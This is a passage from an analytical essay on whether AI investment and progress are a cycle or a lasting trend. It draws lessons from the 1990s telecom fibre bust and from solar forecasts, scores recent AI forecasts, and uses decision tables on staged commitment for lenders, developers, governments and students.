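It could reverse without any cobweb, for two reasons. First, researchers take much of their pay in shares, so their income follows the stock market. If half of a package is in shares and the shares fall by 40%, the package loses 20% of its value even if the salary stays the same. Second, the companies pay salaries from the same outside money they use to buy chips. If that money ran out, hiring would probably be among the first things to stop, because a company can freeze recruitment in a week but is tied to its leases for years.

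AI already speeds up research at these companies, and economists would expect this to raise the value of the researchers who direct it until it can replace them. Past computer science enrolment does not show when that would happen.

Pay and hiring at the frontier are therefore best treated as following investment. They will probably fall if capital spending falls and keep rising if it doesn't. Confidence in this is low because the evidence covers only a few years of rapid growth, all within one boom, and nobody publishes regular data on what frontier researchers earn.

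## What a wrong classification costs

An analyst can leave a series unclassified, but people who lend, build or legislate eventually have to treat it as a cycle or a trend. If they mistake a cycle for a trend, they build too much and pay for capacity that stands idle, while the opposite mistake leaves them underprepared and forces them to catch up later, usually at a higher price. Overbuilding is better documented because it leaves bankruptcies and empty buildings. Underpreparing probably looks rarer than it is, because nobody keeps a list of the power lines that a grid operator should have built ten years ago.

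### The fibre networks of the late 1990s

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year. Network companies were then laying optical fibre across the United States and under the oceans, and traffic growing that fast would have made it hard to lay enough.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, had been collecting figures for the American backbones, the long-distance links that carry internet traffic between cities. Odlyzko, in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, gives these estimates:

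| December | Terabytes per month | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6-fold |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 1.9- to 2.2-fold |

Internet traffic did double every three or four months, but only in 1995 and 1996. After that, it kept growing from its new, higher level, but at its earlier rate. The builders were right that traffic compounds, but they mistook a two-year spurt for the normal pace.

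Simple arithmetic would have exposed the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, as Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth*. Doubling at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic by almost 17 million, enough to send 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, to each of 500 million users, when most of them had modems limited to 28,000. In a message to network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) wrote that executives at the network company UUNet seem to have been mostly describing the capacity of their own network, and that other people repeated the claim as a fact about traffic on the whole internet.

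Internet traffic was also only a small part of the bandwidth in use, as *Growth in the "New Economy"*, an analysis of the American market in the 1990s, pointed out. At the end of 1997 the internet took up about 10% of the bandwidth on long-distance networks and was doubling yearly. Private company lines took up 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and voice calls took up the other 45% and were growing by 10%. Over four years, total demand would therefore grow by a factor of

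0.1 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

If internet traffic doubled every 100 days instead, the same calculation gives growth of about 2,500-fold. By the end of 2001, companies had raised the potential capacity of their long-distance fibre roughly 500-fold by laying more of it and sending far more data down each strand. That would have been too little for the demand they expected, but it was 125 times the actual growth in demand.

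The telecom bust began in 2000. Powell (2002), then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, counted nearly 500,000 lost jobs and more than 60 bankruptcies. The industry had also lost a reported $2 trillion of market value and, by some estimates, owed nearly $1 trillion.

The traffic myth was not the only cause. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the episode can be understood only by considering changes in technology and regulation. Powell blamed earlier regulators for signalling that they would protect new entrants from failure. Others question the size of the physical excess. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separated the miles that companies owned from those they swapped or leased to one another, and found excessive entry only in the swapped and leased miles. Lightwave's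 *Is too much fiber not enough?* notes that engineers have to build for peak demand, so a network with low average use may have less spare capacity than it seems.

Even a company with the right forecast could lose. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, planned on traffic doubling every year. Odlyzko explained on the NANOG mailing list in 2023 that the company also assumed rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. Competitors who believed in much faster growth got them anyway. Global Crossing's expansion into land networks did further damage.

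Cheap capacity did not create enough traffic to save the builders either. On the transatlantic link of the Swiss academic network, traffic from the United States grew at a steady 88% a year for almost five years. The network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, after a period of severe congestion, but traffic growth sped up only briefly. Cheaper AI computing would fill every new data centre only if demand responded much more strongly than that.

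Internet traffic kept growing after the bust. Odlyzko (2017), in *The Growth Rate*, described growth that was still rapid but had been slowing for almost two decades. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) measured traffic growth of 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024 at the exchange points where networks meet.

### Solar forecasts that kept levelling off

Energy forecasters made the opposite mistake about solar power. In 2017 Auke Hoekstra and colleagues compared successive editions of the annual projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, with what had happened. In edition after edition, the IEA projected that yearly installations would stay almost flat, but they kept rising. Its main scenario in 2010 had total solar capacity reaching about 180 gigawatts around 2024, a level the world reached around the start of 2015. By 2024 companies were installing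 roughly 600 gigawatts a year.

The IEA replies that its scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not predictions. That is a fair defence of any one edition, but a weaker one of a long run of misses in the same direction, because a forecaster can expect governments to adopt more generous solar policies as panels get cheaper.

Forecasters also underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. In 2022, Rupert Way, Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline makes solar power 23% cheaper, while a 15% decline makes it 80% cheaper.

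Spain made a costly mistake of this kind in 2007, when it guaranteed a high price for solar electricity and set a target of about 400 megawatts by 2010. Companies installed around 2,600 megawatts in 2008 alone. The government capped the scheme and later cut payments it had promised, and Spanish installations almost stopped in 2009. World installations rose that year, so anyone who judged solar power by Spain would have seen a boom and bust while the global trend was still compounding.

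### Scoring 18 months of AI forecasts

Recent AI forecasts, like the solar ones, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

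| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
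| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a Millennium Prize-type problem around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

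Todd attributes the forecasting errors to misclassification. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or revert to the earlier pace, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the two. A halfway forecast is a reasonable hedge. Starting from a five-hour time horizon, the two growth rates METR's data supported gave 18 or 86 hours a year later. Forecasting their geometric mean, 39 hours, would be wrong by a factor of 2.2 whichever rate held, while picking the wrong rate would be wrong by a factor of 4.8. Todd also misjudged scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although the two are equal on a logarithmic scale.

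Other forecasters did well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on three other benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was lower than this group's forecast for a year earlier, although Todd was more bullish than most fellow panelists. The choice of forecasters can therefore matter as much as how far ahead they look.

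Todd's forecasting errors are not all in the same direction. One forecast, of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Raising every forecast would be the wrong way to correct for these misses. A forecast that extended the internet's old yearly doubling from 1994 was too low by a factor of 23 at the end of 1996. The people who responded to that error by adopting the faster rate overbuilt. AI's faster pace has lasted a little over two years, about as long as the internet's spurt. The main reason to expect it to last longer is that AI now speeds up AI research, which could sustain the acceleration.

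### When a decision does not need a classification

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build for demand that it expects in a few years. It can commit fully, wait, or commit in stages, for instance by securing land and power now and ordering chips later. Its losses, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Growth continues | Demand falls back |
|---|---|---|
| Commit fully | 0 | 60 |
| Wait | 40 | 0 |
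| Commit in stages | 10 | 10 |

Let p be the chance that growth continues. The expected loss is 60(1 − p) from committing and 40p from waiting. These are equal at p = 60%, so a company with only those two choices should commit if p is higher and wait if it is lower. Near 60%, a small change in its estimate of p can reverse the decision.

Staging costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting has an expected cost of 40p, where p is the chance of growth, so staging is better than waiting when p is above 25%. A full commitment has an expected cost of 60(1 − p), so staging is better than full commitment when p is below about 83%. Two analysts who put the chance of growth at 35% and 75% disagree about the trend, but both should recommend staging.

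The third option, staging, also makes a better classification less valuable. At p = 60%, committing and waiting both have an expected loss of 24, so a company with only those choices should pay up to 24 for certainty. If staging is also available, certainty is worth at most 10. Most statistical evidence falls far short of certainty. With 30 yearly observations, failing to reject a unit root raised the probability of one from 50% to only 52%. If the company loosely reads that as the chance of growth, the test doesn't change its decision. With 100 observations, the probability rose to 89%, which on the same reading would justify a full commitment.

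The range in which staging is best depends on the loss from staging. If that loss is 20, staging is best only between 50% and 67%, and if it is 24 or more, staging is never best. The range widens if one of the other losses would be ruinous. A company that would go bankrupt if demand fell back might count that loss as 180 instead of 60, and it should then commit fully only above 94%.

Staging can be expensive when competitors are racing for the same sites, chips and customers. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which higher scores are better for the company:

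| | Competitor invests | Competitor does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Company invests | 2 | 4 |
| Company does not invest | 1 | 3 |

Each company scores higher by investing, whatever its competitor does, so both invest and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither invested. If Goswami is right, heavy spending is weak evidence that companies expect growth to last, because they would spend either way. Goswami calls the model an approximation, since a competitor's lead also changes the company's later options. The model also leaves out staged investment, and a company that can keep up with half the spending doesn't face this dilemma.

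### Whether AI works and whether the bets pay off

A financial bust and continued technical progress can happen in the same years. American internet traffic doubled again in 2001 while telecoms companies were collapsing. Q-Cells and Suntech had each been the world's largest maker of solar cells or panels, and they became insolvent in 2012 and 2013 as solar power spread and got cheaper. Goswami therefore treats "does AI work?" and "do today's bets pay off?" as separate questions, which gives four outcomes:

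| | Revenue arrives in time | Revenue disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities keep advancing | Investment earns its return | The technology succeeds and many of its funders lose money |
| Capabilities level off | A smaller, stable industry with two or three surviving developers | A hard correction, in which several developers fail |

Goswami thinks AI is a "productive bubble" whose infrastructure will probably outlast the companies that paid for it. Britain's railway investors of the 1840s received average dividends of about 2%, against the 10% promoters had promised, but the country had a 6,000-mile network by 1850. The comparison suits data-centre buildings and grid connections better than chips, which lose most of their value within a few years. Goswami also notes that a gas plant or reactor built for a single site is hard to repurpose if the site's demand never comes.

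The paper's evidence of a revenue gap is already becoming outdated. It compares about $560 billion of investment by the four largest cloud companies in 2024 and 2025 with roughly $35 billion of revenue from AI. By July 2026, the month Goswami published, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. The figures cover different companies, so one can't be subtracted from another, but revenue has clearly grown fast since 2025.

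Goswami expects the speed of adoption to decide between the two columns, drawing on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology". They argue that AI methods improve quickly, useful applications take longer, and adoption is slowest because organisations have to retrain staff, change how they work and learn when to trust the results. American factories took about 30 years to get large productivity gains from electric motors because they first had to redesign their floors. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

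The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress by a lot. They see a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will outperform top experts at almost every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has held up fairly well, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described, according to Todd. But it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

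Todd's scores support each side on different indicators. Capabilities exceeded nearly every forecast, as the AI Futures Project would expect, while GDP and employment barely moved, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. Revenue is harder to explain on the slow-adoption view, because customers were paying for AI sooner than forecasters predicted.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI progress depends on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts it. Hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly, but a few AI companies can adopt their own tools in weeks and use them to build better models. If research inside those companies is enough to keep capabilities accelerating, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the economic effects but not the technology. If further progress depends on revenue from hospitals and banks, slow adoption would eventually limit both the technology and its economic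 effects. Evidence that the companies' research slowed after their revenue fell would favour Kapoor and colleagues.

### Different losses for different people

Lenders need the most confidence in growth. Suppose a lender earns 8% if a data centre succeeds and gets back only 40% of the loan if it fails. The loan breaks even when the chance of success is 60/68, or about 88%. A shareholder who will either double the investment or lose all of it breaks even at 50%. Lenders can commit in stages by making loans shorter than the life of the chips and paying out money as customers sign contracts. Builders also have to forecast what their rivals will build, which Global Crossing got wrong.

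Waiting may hurt an AI developer more than a lender, because customers and researchers can move to a competitor. But developers that depend on outside money can go bankrupt if they commit too early. OpenAI announced about $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments in 2025, when its annual revenue was around $20 billion. Some such commitments can be reduced. Goswami cites a report that Nvidia cut its planned investment in OpenAI from $100 billion to $30 billion.

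Governments can make either mistake with public money, and they can also encourage companies to make one. If lenders expect a rescue, they will finance projects that they would otherwise refuse. Powell argued that investors did this in telecoms. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government guarantee for data-centre loans, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout the same day. Cutting back too far also does harm. British funding for AI took ten years to recover from the cuts after 1973. Some preparations are useful in either case. Extra grid capacity can serve other customers if data centres don't come, and staff who can test AI systems are useful even if the systems stop improving. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI, and much of the work of building it would be worth doing at any pace of progress.

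Safety researchers work on risks that grow with capability, so a stock-market crash is a poor reason for them to slow down. If preparing for progress that never comes would do 5 units of harm, and being unprepared for progress that does come would do 100, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of continued progress is above 5/105, or about 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and repeated false alarms would add to the harm of preparing because people stop listening. Choosing between long and short projects is harder. Work that takes ten years has little value if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, but if it is wrong, a plan made only of one-year projects would leave the field with little to build on. Dividing effort between the two is the research equivalent of committing in stages.

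If AI keeps getting better at programming, a data centre is more likely to find customers, which helps its lender, but a computing graduate may have a harder time finding a first job. Avoiding computing can also be a mistake, as it was for students who did so after the dot-com crash and missed the strong job market of the 2010s. Students can't spread their risk across several careers, but many universities let them put off choosing a major for a year or two, or combine computing with a subject such as health. Waiting a year has little downside and may bring better evidence on entry-level hiring.
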